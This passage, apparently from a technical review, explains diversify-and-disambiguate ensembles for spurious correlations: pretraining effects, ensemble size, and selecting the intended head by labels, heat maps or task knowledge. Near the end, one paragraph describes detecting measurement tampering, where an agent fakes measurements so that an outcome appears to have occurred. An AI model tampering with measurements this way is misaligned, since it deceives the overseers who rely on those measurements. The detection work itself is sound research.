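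Networks often learn useful features that their last layer doesn't use. Teney and colleagues' 2022 experiments on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, are good evidence for this. They took a network already trained on the source hospitals, froze its features and fitted new linear classifiers to them. A new classifier trained in the ordinary way had 68.4% accuracy on the test hospital, the same as the original network. When they trained 12 classifiers with the gradient and natural-variation penalties, the best one reached 81.6%, and fine-tuning and combining classifiers raised this to 82.5%.

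The best classifier was picked using test labels, so a user without such labels couldn't count on this accuracy. But the features were frozen, so they must already have contained the information behind the improvement. Other pretrained networks gave a similar relative improvement, though the final accuracy depended heavily on the network. Unlike in the cow example, the correlation was not designed to be complete, which may have made the network more likely to learn the useful features during its original training.

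More recent work on last-layer retraining supports the reply but also shows its limits. This technique trains a network normally, then replaces its last layer with one fitted to held-out data. It can work only if the network has learned both the intended and the spurious feature, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining sometimes helps even when the held-out data seem as unbalanced as the training data, and their experiments suggest this is mainly because the held-out data have better group balance. When the balance was really the same, retraining did no better than ordinary training.

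For the cow photographs, a new last layer fitted to more source data would be no better than the old one. Even with good frozen features, training a classifier to rely on the animal requires either disagreement on target data or some target labels.

Outside vision, pretrained features can be much less useful. *Big Models, Small Gains* (2026) tested frozen features from time-series forecasting models on six datasets, including motion-sensor readings, brain signals and seismograms. The features never reliably beat the best conventional method, even with few labels. These tests did not involve spurious correlations, but they are a reason not to assume that large pretrained models in every field have already learned the intended feature.

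A user can check this before training an ensemble. In the running example, they would only need to collect some labeled photographs of cows and camels against plain backgrounds and fit a linear head to the photographs' frozen features. If the head can't separate the animals, the heads of an ensemble on that backbone probably won't either.

The accuracy in this check should be high, not just above chance. In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025), frozen lower layers gave accuracy significantly above chance even on a new task uncorrelated with the original one. *Big Models, Small Gains* found that a forecasting model with random weights reached 55 to 69% accuracy on recordings of insect wingbeats, compared with 21 to 26% for simple loudness statistics.

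### The effect of architecture and pretraining

The results still depend on pretraining when the backbone is trainable. Benoit and colleagues tested D-BAT and DivDis with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on the complete-correlation version of Waterbirds and on Office-Home, where the networks trained on product pictures and clip art and then classified ordinary photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and average accuracy for Office-Home. ViT is a vision transformer, and MAE and DINO are ways of pretraining one without labels.

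| Network and pretraining | D-BAT, Waterbirds | DivDis, Waterbirds | D-BAT, Office-Home | DivDis, Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 15.0% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 57.2% | 22.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT, MAE | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 47.6% | 11.2% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

The best network beat the second best by 10 to 21 points in each column. For DivDis on Waterbirds, the second best was a ResNet-50 with another kind of label-free pretraining, at 49.4%. No network was best on both datasets. The ViT pretrained with labels was the best for DivDis on Office-Home and one of the worst on Waterbirds.

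On Office-Home, the choice of network affected accuracy far more than the disagreement objective did. Switching from the ResNet-50 to the ViT, both pretrained with labels, raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 58.3% to 75.9%, and D-BAT added only 3.3 points more. On Waterbirds, the disagreement objective made a large difference with a suitable network. With the label-pretrained ResNet-50, ordinary training reached 30.1% and D-BAT reached 67.7%.

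ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted which network would work best. The ViT with MAE pretraining had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, but it scored 12 to 32 points below the best network in every column. The ViT with DINO pretraining, which ranked third on ImageNet, failed with DivDis on both datasets.

Chen and colleagues, however, found that Project and Probe improved with backbones that scored better on ImageNet. The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues compared five frozen backbones, two of them from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Benoit and colleagues pretrained all their backbones on ImageNet and ranked them by accuracy after fine-tuning, which doesn't measure how easily a linear head can use the features from before fine-tuning.

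Part of the spread between networks probably comes from the training settings, because Benoit and colleagues used the same learning rate for every network on these two datasets. One ResNet-50 pretrained without labels reached only 20.6% on Office-Home even with ordinary training, which suggests that the learning rate suited some networks badly. The training settings are less likely to explain the need for pretraining, because the networks without it did so poorly on both datasets.

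In a further test of networks without pretraining, Benoit and colleagues measured how natural a rule is for a network. They trained two copies of the network on the rule's labels, from different random starts, and counted how often the copies agreed on new images. On Waterbirds, the copies agreed 84% of the time for the true labels, 55% for random labels, and about 90% for the rules that D-BAT and DivDis found without pretraining. The predictors had therefore learned consistent rules that were natural for the network, but their worst-group accuracy was below 30%, so those rules were not about the birds.

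Pretraining therefore matters because it affects which rules are easy to learn, as well as what information the features contain. The second predictor tends to learn an easy rule that the first has not used. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found a related effect in single vision transformers, where the training method significantly affected how much a model relied on the intended and incidental parts of ImageNet images.

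### How new target data can reverse the ranking

The best network also depends on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT with CIFAR-10. The intended rule split the dataset's ten image classes into two groups of five. They also took two artificial rules from earlier work, one easy for an MLP (a plain, fully connected network) to learn and the other easy for a ResNet18.

The source data contained only images on which all three rules agreed, about 12,000 in total. Ordinary training should therefore lead each network to its own favored rule, and so should the first stage of D-BAT. Benoit and colleagues then built two sets of unlabeled target data and left the source data unchanged:

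| Target data | Spurious ratio of the MLP's rule | Spurious ratio of the ResNet18's rule | MLP accuracy | ResNet18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0 | 0.5 | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Second set | 0.5 | 0 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network did well when its favored rule was always wrong on the target data and came close to chance when that rule was right half the time. This is consistent with D-BAT working best at a spurious ratio of 0, and it means the same photographs can suit one network and not another. A vision transformer and a ResNet18 showed the same reversal, but the difference was smaller for the transformer, which scored 76.4% on its favorable set and 68.1% on the other.

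Benoit and colleagues built these datasets to produce the reversal, so real data will rarely show one as clear. They tested only D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to depend on the combination in a similar way. They suggest, but did not test, giving each predictor a different architecture and pretraining to make the ensemble less dependent on one choice.

The hundred or so labels used to estimate the spurious ratio for one network can be reused for every candidate. For D-BAT, the most promising network may be the one whose ordinary classifier is least accurate on the labelled target inputs, if that classifier fits the source data well and its errors come from a single spurious rule.

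## Deciding how many predictors to train, and whether the intended one is among them

The disambiguate stage can choose only among the predictors the diversify stage produced. If all of them classify by the ground or by the brightness of the photograph, more labels won't turn any of them into an animal classifier. Benoit and colleagues therefore call the diversify stage the most critical one, and their experiments assume that an oracle makes the best choice afterwards.

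Training more predictors is an obvious precaution. The number needed depends on how many rules fit the source data, and in principle an enormous number do.

### Counting the rules that fit

If there are two possible labels, a flexible network can fit the source data and still label n other inputs in any of 2ⁿ ways. For 20 photographs, there are 1,048,576 possible labelings, and only one is entirely correct.

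Allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of predictors needed, but it remains large. A predictor with at most two mistakes on 20 photographs is at least 90% accurate. Each predictor differs in at most two places from 211 of the 1,048,576 possible label patterns: its own, 20 that differ in one place and 190 that differ in two. An ensemble would therefore need at least 1,048,576 / 211 predictors, or about 5,000, to guarantee that one is at least 90% accurate whatever the true labels are. For 100 photographs, the same calculation gives more than 10¹⁶ predictors.

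Making the predictors disagree does not solve this problem. In their Proposition 2, Benoit and colleagues show that N unlabeled inputs leave room for 2N − 1 predictors that agree pairwise on at most half of the inputs, none of which is right more than half the time. Suppose there are four inputs and the true labels are 1111. The seven predictors are then

0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110.

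Any two of the predictors agree on either two inputs or none. The first gets every label wrong, and each of the others gets two right.

The proof uses a Hadamard code, a set of 2N strings of N bits in which any two strings differ in at least half of their bits. It flips the same bits in every string so that one string matches the true labels. This does not change how many bits any two strings differ in, so the other 2N − 1 strings are each wrong in at least half of their bits. Such a code exists whenever N is a power of two, though not for every N. With 1,024 photographs, 2,047 predictors could satisfy the limit on agreement without any beating chance. The paper extends the result to any prime number of classes. With three classes and nine inputs, there can be 26 predictors that are each right at most a third of the time.

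DivDis's label-frequency term doesn't rule out such ensembles. If the true labels are 1100 instead, flipping the last two digits of each string gives a set that includes 0011, 1010 and 1001. All three have balanced answers and are independent of each other, so their DivDis target loss is zero, but their accuracies are 0%, 50% and 50%.

Proposition 2 is a worst-case result. It shows that a diverse ensemble can be useless, but doesn't establish how often training would produce one. In the four-input example, an eighth predictor that met the same limit on agreement would have to be 1111, the intended rule, but that requires training twice as many predictors as there are inputs.

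### Why a few predictors may still be enough

The usual argument for a small ensemble is that simplicity bias leads training to the simplest rules that fit the data, and a few predictors can cover those.

Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads with DivDis on an example with points in a square, where the source data fill only two opposite quadrants. Together, the heads spanned the whole range of straight boundaries that fit the source data, including the diagonal one that blends the two features.

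This is close to an ideal case. A straight boundary that fits the source data must pass through the center of the square, so only its angle can vary, over a range of 90 degrees. If 20 boundaries were evenly spaced over that range, every other allowed boundary would be within about 2.4 degrees of one of them, and the two would disagree on at most about 2% of the target points. With only a horizontal and a vertical boundary, both heads would be wrong on 25% of the points in the worst case, where the intended boundary follows the diagonal. A deep network has far more than one degree of freedom, so the success of 20 heads here doesn't mean that 20 would cover the possible rules for photographs.

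In a version with three input features, Lee and colleagues trained two, three and five heads. The heads depended on different features, whereas independently trained models used a roughly equal mix of all three features. Having heads that depend on different features helps if the intended rule uses only one.

Benoit and colleagues provide evidence about real images with agreement scores, which measure how often two copies of a network trained on the same rule agree on new images. They computed the scores for Waterbirds and for a task with two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes, where an artificial rule was completely correlated with the labels in the source data. The networks were not pretrained.

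| Network | Agreement, true labels | Agreement, D-BAT's rule | Agreement, DivDis's rule | Accuracy, D-BAT | Accuracy, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 83% | 82% | 81% | 60.1% | 57.3% |
| MLP | 80% | 89% | 85% | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| Vision transformer | 76% | 90% | 87% | 59.2% | 57.7% |

Two ResNets agreed only 63% of the time when the images outside the source data had random labels. The predictors had therefore learned rules that these networks learn easily, which supports the reply to the counting argument. But their accuracy was only 6 to 10 points above chance, so the rules they learned were mostly not the intended one.

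Earlier work that Benoit and colleagues build on had found many labelings of CIFAR-10 that networks learn consistently but that match no human category. The list of simple rules can therefore be long, and pretraining seems to change its order. On Waterbirds, pretraining raised DivDis's worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 81.3%, while the agreement score stayed high, at 86%.

### Experiments with three to 64 predictors

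Benoit and colleagues tested whether extra predictors could make up for a less suitable network. They took the second-best network for each method and dataset and increased the number of predictors, K. The table shows the accuracy of the best predictor in each ensemble (worst-group accuracy for the complete-correlation version of Waterbirds). The last column shows the same measure for the best network with two predictors.

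| Dataset and method | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | Best network, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

The largest gain, 2.3 points for DivDis on Waterbirds, is well within the variation between training runs. D-BAT's figures cannot fall, because it adds new models without changing the old ones. D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth models scored about 45% on Waterbirds, well below its second.

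A calculation suggests why later D-BAT models add little when there are only two labels. Suppose that the first two models are certain and give opposite answers for a photograph, and that a third gives "cow" a probability of p. Its average penalty for agreeing with them is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.5. Once two models disagree, the best a third can do is to be undecided. Office-Home has 65 classes, so a third model there can give an answer that differs from both.

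DivDis has a similar problem in the cow example. When one head already follows the ground and another the animal, a third head adds 0.69 to the total mutual information if it copies one of them, 0.43 if it follows a mixed rule, and only 0.26 if it is undecided on the mismatched photographs.

Benoit and colleagues also trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds, and the best head's accuracy fell as the number of heads grew. Their preliminary explanation is that with more than about eight heads, training no longer minimizes the disagreement loss well, because the loss is averaged over all pairs of heads.

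The cow example shows how strong this effect could be. Two heads that are both undecided on the mismatched photographs have a mutual information of 0.131, so replacing them with a ground head and an animal head lowers the loss by 0.131. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, and if the other 62 heads remain undecided, the same replacement lowers the average by only 0.00006, so the loss barely favors learning the animal rule. Benoit and colleagues suggest taking the maximum over pairs, which might help, as might a larger weight on the disagreement term, but they report no test of either. Rubinstein and colleagues compare one random pair per batch, which amounts to the same average over many batches.

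More predictors do help when the data contain more features to find. On the collages of four tiles, Lee and colleagues compared two heads with four:

| Best head on each test set | Digit | House number | Garment | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

They call the correct number of heads crucial here. Even with one head per tile, though, DivDis hardly learned to recognize the vehicle.

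Teney and colleagues varied the number of classifiers on the same task more widely. The best classifier for each of the four test sets averaged 73.7% accuracy with 8 classifiers, 72.9% with 16, 76.9% with 32, 77.0% with 64 and 78.5% with 96. Many of the additional classifiers were redundant, since even in large collections more relied on the digit and the garment than on the other two tiles. On BAR's activity photographs, going from 8 to 64 classifiers raised the best accuracy only from 66.8% to 67.1%. Using test labels to pick the best of more classifiers could produce a gain that small by chance.

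Averaging an ensemble's predictions is different from selecting one predictor, and it works better with larger ensembles. Rubinstein and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 48.7% to 53.8% by going from 5 to 50 predictors. That gain does not show that any single predictor had learned a better rule. When they picked the best member of each ensemble, their method was only on par with the strongest baselines. In ensembles of five, the best member's accuracy on ImageNet-R was 45.4% from varying the training settings alone, 44.3% with D-BAT's loss, and 40.8% with DivDis.

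### Several spurious features at once

Suppose every cow in the source data stands on grass in sunshine and every camel stands on sand under clouds. Animal, ground and weather then form eight combinations. The source labels determine the answer for two of them, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules, compared with four if only animal and ground varied. A fourth such feature would raise the number to 16,384. Only three of the 64 rules, and four of the 16,384, use a single feature.

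If the features are independent in the target data, a DivDis head that uses the ground and one that uses the weather have zero mutual information, as does either one paired with a head that uses the animal. Two heads will probably learn the two easiest features. A third head can stay independent of each by using the animal, but it could also do so by predicting "cow" whenever an odd number of the three features point to a cow. That rule fits every source label but is right about the animal only half the time in the target data. The loss does not exclude it, so the user has to rely on the rule being harder for a network to learn than the animal.

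D-BAT can miss the animal rule for another reason. If its first model follows the ground, the second gets the lowest penalty by contradicting the ground on all six combinations that the source labels leave open. This rule blends the animal and the weather, agreeing with each on 75% of the photographs when the eight combinations are equally common. The first two models then contradict each other on every open combination, so the penalty pushes a third model toward uncertain predictions instead of toward the animal. A real network may learn a simpler rule than the blend, even though that rule disagrees less with the first model.

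ACE also becomes harder to use with more heads. With five independent and balanced concepts, each of its 30 disagreement patterns covers 1/32 of the target data, or two inputs in a batch of 64. If the user sets the lower bound on the mix rate to 0.1 and divides it equally among the patterns, the quota for each one rounds down to zero.

### Complex intended rules and mixed heads

Teney and colleagues point out that harder tasks have more spurious patterns that are simpler than the intended rule. If ordinary training finds the simplest rule, every other rule is at least as complex, and an ensemble may include many predictors that learn spurious rules before one learns the intended rule. For example, a rule based on the shape of a cow may come after rules based on the color of the ground, the height of the horizon and the brightness of the sky.

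Lee and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by adding noise to one feature in the square, which made the intended boundary harder to learn. Two DivDis heads still recovered both boundaries. But the square has only two features, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when many rules are easier to learn than the intended one.

Each predictor may also capture only part of the intended rule. Teney and colleagues warn that training too few predictors may produce one that mixes robust and spurious features, and that training too many may split a robust solution across several. For example, one predictor might recognize cows by their horns and another by their legs, and each would fail when that part of the animal is hidden. The user then needs to combine predictors rather than choose one. Daniels and colleagues also allow that the intended classifier may be some function of the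 learned ones.

The two-head collage results probably include a mixed head. When the tiles are independent, a head that follows the digit on 98.1% of images can agree with the house number on at most 51.9%. The other head must therefore have produced the scores of 66.5% on house numbers and 62.5% on garments, unless those scores are averages over runs with different outcomes.

The amount of mixing can also depend on the target data. For points in a square, Benoit and colleagues derive the angle of the second boundary when DivDis trains its predictors in sequence. At a spurious ratio of 0.25, that boundary is 34 degrees from the intended one. The second predictor would be right on 83% of evenly spread test points, so it could be mistaken for a noisy version of the intended rule.

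Daniels and colleagues argue that confident disagreement protects ACE against such blends. Training on fixed labels pushes the boundary between classes into regions with few inputs, and they assume that human concepts have their boundaries there too. This is plausible for cows and camels, since few animals look like something in between. Confident disagreement would not help with the square, because the points there are spread evenly.

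### Signs that the intended rule is missing

If the intended rule is in the ensemble, one head should predict almost all of the queried labels correctly. The clearest sign that the rule is missing is that every head gets the same examples wrong. For example, a head that relies on the ground and a head that relies on brightness would both label a cow on sand in a dark photograph as a camel.

When there are only two possible labels, heads that disagree on an input can't all be wrong, so this warning can never appear there. Lee and colleagues query the inputs with the most disagreement, which is efficient for choosing between heads but misses the mistakes they share. A user should therefore also label some target inputs on which all the heads agree, which a random sample will normally include.

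If two heads get similar numbers of labels right on inputs where they disagree, such as nine and seven out of 16, the intended rule is probably neither of them. On a random sample of 16 target inputs, a head with 95% accuracy would get 12 or fewer right less than 1% of the time.

A large ensemble can hide the absence of the intended predictor, because some head may score well by luck. If two heads guess binary labels independently, the chance that at least one gets 13 or more of 16 right is about 2%. With 64 heads, it is about 50%. Testing the highest-scoring head on a few fresh labels guards against this.

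Some checks need no labels. Rubinstein and colleagues count how many different answers an ensemble gives to each image. On slightly corrupted ImageNet images, five networks with different seeds gave 1.09 answers on average, and five trained with either D-BAT's loss or DivDis gave 1.04, so these ensembles contained little more than one rule. A high count doesn't prove quality, since the strongly diversified version of their own method gave five different answers to nearly every ordinary image, and almost all of them were wrong. When there are only two labels, a user can instead measure how often each pair of heads agrees on the target inputs and how many heads are undecided, because copies and undecided heads don't add to the number of rules the ensemble covers.

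Retraining the whole ensemble from other random seeds is also worthwhile. If new rules keep appearing, the ensemble is too small to cover what the network can easily learn. If the same rules appear each time, the intended one may still be missing, since agreement scores on CIFAR-10 were high for rules that were barely better than chance.

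## Selecting the intended predictor with labels or human judgment

When one head in an ensemble predicts from the animal and another predicts from the ground, someone has to choose between them. Held-out source data can't settle the choice, and according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), ordinary validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data.

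### Labeling the most disputed inputs

Lee and colleagues normally use active querying. They score every target input by how far apart the heads' predictions are,

D(x) = Σ_{pairs} |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|,

and ask for the labels of the m inputs with the highest scores, usually 16 for two heads. If the animal head gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 for a cow on sand and the ground head gives it 0.05, the score is 0.9. A cow on grass scores zero if both heads are equally confident.

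When two heads disagree on an input that has only two possible labels, exactly one of them is right. If one head is the intended rule, a single correct label for that input is enough to identify it. Lee and colleagues found that one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head on images of a digit joined to a car or truck.

Random querying took about 32 labels on the same task. Many random inputs are matched, and labeling those doesn't help choose between the heads because both get them right. In the cow example with spurious ratio r, m random labels include no mismatched photograph with probability r^m. Five labels therefore include at least one 97% of the time when r = 0.5, but it takes 29 labels to reach 95% when r = 0.9. The ratio was 0.5 for the digits and vehicles, so two perfect heads would have needed far fewer than 32 labels. The vehicle head probably made many mistakes,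 since Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of only a little over 75% for this task.

A person can also label randomly chosen inputs before training starts, and the user can reuse those labels for every later ensemble. Unlike labels for the inputs the heads disagree on most, these labels give a fair estimate of the chosen head's accuracy on the target data.

### How many random labels are enough

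Lee and colleagues prove a bound for random labels. Let N be the number of heads and Δ the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best on the target data. To select the best head with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over m random examples can stray from its true value. The chance that one head's measured error rate is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). If no head's measurement is off by that much, the best head still has the lowest measured error. The chance that at least one of the N measurements is off by that much is at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2), and setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

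For a failure probability of 5%, the bound gives these numbers:

| Heads | Gap Δ | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 877 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 63 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 1,570 |

The number of labels needed to identify the best head depends much more on the accuracy gap between the top two heads than on the number of heads. Adding heads can still increase the number of labels needed, because each new head may come close to the best one and shrink the gap. If the user only wants a good head, a near-tie matters less than the table suggests, because mistaking a head that is one point worse for the best one loses only that point of accuracy.

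The bound greatly overestimates the number of labels needed for clean rules. At a spurious ratio of 0.9, the animal rule is always right and the ground rule is wrong on 10% of the target data, so the gap is 0.1 and the bound gives 877 labels. The earlier calculation shows that 29 are enough. The bound is larger because it must hold for any pattern of errors and treats each head's error rate as a separate measurement. Comparing the heads on the same photographs is more efficient, because photographs on which they agree don't affect the comparison.

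The bound doesn't apply to active querying, whose inputs are not a random sample.

### Experiments with 4 to 128 labels

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two ways of training on target labels, using the complete-correlation versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. Each method received between 4 and 128 labeled examples. The first alternative added them to the source data as minority examples and trained a network as usual. The second, deep feature reweighting, trained a network on the source data and then refitted its last layer to a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group.

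With four labels, DivDis had higher worst-group accuracy than either alternative had with 128. DivDis also used labels much more efficiently than the alternatives when the examples it labeled were chosen at random.

The comparison isn't entirely equal, because DivDis had also trained on unlabeled target images, which the alternatives did not use. But the alternatives' labels were unusually informative because someone had picked them by group. The result is good evidence that a few labels help more when the network has already learned a useful second rule. It doesn't show that selecting a head is better than fine-tuning when labels are plentiful. Fine-tuning can continue to benefit from more labels, whereas selection can't once the best head is known.

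### Wrong labels, near-ties and unrepresentative queries

With two heads and two possible labels, each label for a disputed input counts in favor of one head. Let q be the probability that it favors the better one. If the labels are independent, the head with the most correct answers is the better one with these probabilities:

| q | 1 label | 5 labels | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
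| 0.9 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 79% |

The one-label result depends on the first row. If one head is perfect but the annotator mislabels 10% of the photographs, q is 0.9. If the better head is also wrong on 10% of the disputed photographs, q falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. When the heads are almost equally accurate, q is close to 0.5 and even 15 labels don't help much.

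More labels don't help if the queries are unrepresentative. The 16 highest-scoring photographs might be consecutive frames of one cow on one beach, so labeling them all would provide little more information than labeling one. Or suppose one head is right on two thirds of the disputed photographs, but the highest scores all belong to snow scenes, where the other head is right. Active querying then selects the worse head, no matter how many snow scenes the annotator labels. Choosing at random among all the disputed inputs avoids this problem and wastes no labels on inputs where the heads agree.

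The evidence from larger collections of models is mixed. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) tested ways of finding the best of many existing models on 26 tasks. They measured cumulative regret, which is the selected model's shortfall from the best one, summed over the first 100 labels. Labeling the inputs on which the models disagreed most gave more regret than labeling random inputs on 14 of the 26 tasks. Compared with random labeling, it reduced cumulative regret from 216.6 to 6.9 on PACS but raised it from 175.2 to 311.6 on tissue images from Camelyon17. Nobody had trained these models to disagree, and most tasks had dozens or hundreds of them, so an input with high disagreement may often have been merely difficult, and labeling by disagreement is better suited to two heads that follow different features.

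Kay and colleagues' own method, CODA, estimates how often each model confuses each class with the others, then selects the example whose label should reveal the most about which model is best. On more than half of the tasks, it found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels. But its initial estimates treat the models' pooled prediction as the truth. If four heads follow the ground and one follows the animal, the animal head starts with the lowest rating, which the labels must then correct. CODA also did worse than random labeling on two tasks where one class was rare. On one of them, it eventually selected a model that gave the same answer for every input.

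Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, update their ratings without using consensus in this way. They assume that the best model errs at a fixed rate e. When one model gets a label right and another gets it wrong, the odds in favor of the first rise by a factor of (1 − e)/e. At e = 0.1 the factor is 9, so a lead of two labels makes a head 99% likely to be the better of two. At e = 0.4 the factor is 1.5, and a lead of eight labels gives 96%. Their method needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best model. They also found that setting e to the best model's real error rate could give single labels too much weight, and that higher values often worked better. A higher value also makes sense for an ensemble, because a user rarely knows beforehand how cleanly the heads have separated the features.

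### Looking at heat maps

A person may be able to choose a head without labeling any target inputs. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts of an image that raise the score of a class. It uses the feature maps A₁, A₂, … from the last convolutional layer of a network, each of which is a coarse grid showing where one learned pattern occurs. For each map, the program averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get a weight a_k. The heat map is

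max(0, Σ_k a_k A_k),

enlarged to the size of the image. Heads on a shared backbone have the same feature maps, so their heat maps differ only through the weights. If a feature map responds to both the cow and the grass around it, the heat maps can look alike even though the heads behave differently.

Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to two heads trained on the joined images. On a source image, the heads predicted the same label, but one head's heat map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could pick the right head from that one image. Six more images were just as clear. They suggest automating the comparison with datasets in which people have outlined the objects.

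This is an easy case for a heat map, because the digit and the vehicle occupy separate halves of the image and both are clearly visible. Other tests give less consistent results. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to recognize automobiles by a white square in the corner. The Grad-CAM map peaked on the square in every marked image, and it peaked in the same corner in 92% of images without the square. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier had learned to rely on a colored patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the classifier's reliance on the patch. Heat maps are therefore safest on images that contain both candidate features, as every source photograph does when the correlation is complete.

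People can also miss a shortcut they aren't looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that the classifier relied on a spurious signal. With the warning, the only one that helped was a method that tests the model's response to a concept the user names, and it helped only when the signal was visible.

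The study included a heat map related to Grad-CAM, but not Grad-CAM itself. In separate tests, Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps could make a normal model falsely appear to rely on a spurious signal. A person comparing two heads has an easier task than the study's participants, because the difference between the heat maps suggests what to look for.

That advantage disappears if people can't see the difference. Adebayo and colleagues' methods had more trouble revealing a blurred background than a text tag. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans even when people can't see the cues. Two heads' heat maps might both cover the lungs even though one head detects disease and the other detects sex.

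### Showing examples that each head scores highly

A person can also judge a head by looking at the images it classifies most confidently. The heads must disagree on these images, since otherwise both heads' most confident cow images would show cows on grass. With two heads, the program can rank target images by p₁(cow) × p₂(camel) to find those that only the first head classifies as cows, and by p₁(camel) × p₂(cow) to find those that only the second does. The top images from one ranking would show cows on sand, and those from the other would show camels on grass. The user picks the head whose images show cows.

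This choice uses the same information as labeling the disputed images, but the user can look at a dozen at once and may recognize the rule behind them. It also works when the user can't put the intended rule into words. An application to the video game CoinRun relied on a single human choice between two goals.

The top-ranked images are extreme cases, so they can make a head seem to rely on one feature when it relies on more. A head that relies partly on the animal and partly on brightness might rank bright pictures of cows first, and these would look just like the top images from a head that relies only on the animal. Adding some disputed images with middling scores would show the difference.

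### Selection without labels

Daniels and colleagues use ACE's label-free validation loss to choose the training settings, the stopping point, and the assumed lower bound on the mix rate, but not to choose the intended head. In their experiments, they used labeled test data to match each head to a concept.

No version of that loss can be used to select the intended head if the target term treats both heads alike. Swapping the animal head and the ground head turns every (0, 1) disagreement into a (1, 0) disagreement and leaves the total loss unchanged. The DivDis loss is also unchanged when its heads are swapped.

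Low source loss doesn't reliably identify a well-separated pair of ACE heads either. Daniels and colleagues found that lower source loss tended to accompany higher test error for ACE, and that the two were roughly uncorrelated for DivDis. For D-BAT, lower source loss accompanied lower test error, probably because too much pressure to disagree makes its predictors mispredict source labels.

Confidence on unlabeled data is another possible criterion for choosing a head, but evidence from a related setting is discouraging. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, adapted an image classifier to blurred photographs five times with a method that makes its predictions more confident, changing only the random seed. The final entropy, which measures uncertainty, ranged only from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.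 The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. There is no reason to expect confidence to work better here, because a ground head can be just as confident about a cow on sand as an animal head.

Knowledge about the task can sometimes replace labels. Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to measurement tampering, where a classifier must tell whether an outcome really occurred or an agent only made the measurements look good. In their data, the agent never tampers when the outcome is real, so the intended head must answer "no" wherever the two heads disagree. They trained only for that pattern of disagreement, which distinguishes the intended head from the other. A hospital could use the same approach if it knew that every patient with a chest drain in its target data had a collapsed lung. A lung head and a drain head would then disagree only about patients with a collapsed lung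 but no drain, and the lung head would answer "yes" for them.

### When people cannot judge the disputed inputs

The inputs that separate two heads can be the hardest to label. A collapsed lung without a drain may be faint on an X-ray, and an annotator who is used to seeing drains may miss it. If annotators wrongly label 60% of the disputed X-rays, 15 labels select the drain head 79% of the time (the last row of the earlier table with the two heads swapped). More labels from the same annotators would make the wrong choice more likely.

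Because only a few labels are needed, a hospital that can't afford a second scan for ten thousand patients may be able to afford one for ten, or have several specialists review each disputed image. If no better source of truth exists for any disputed input, labels can't identify the intended head, and the user has to rely on knowledge about the task or leave the choice open.

Active querying selects a head even when every head is wrong, so the user should still check the selected head's accuracy on a random sample of target inputs.

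### Averaging, weighting and abstaining

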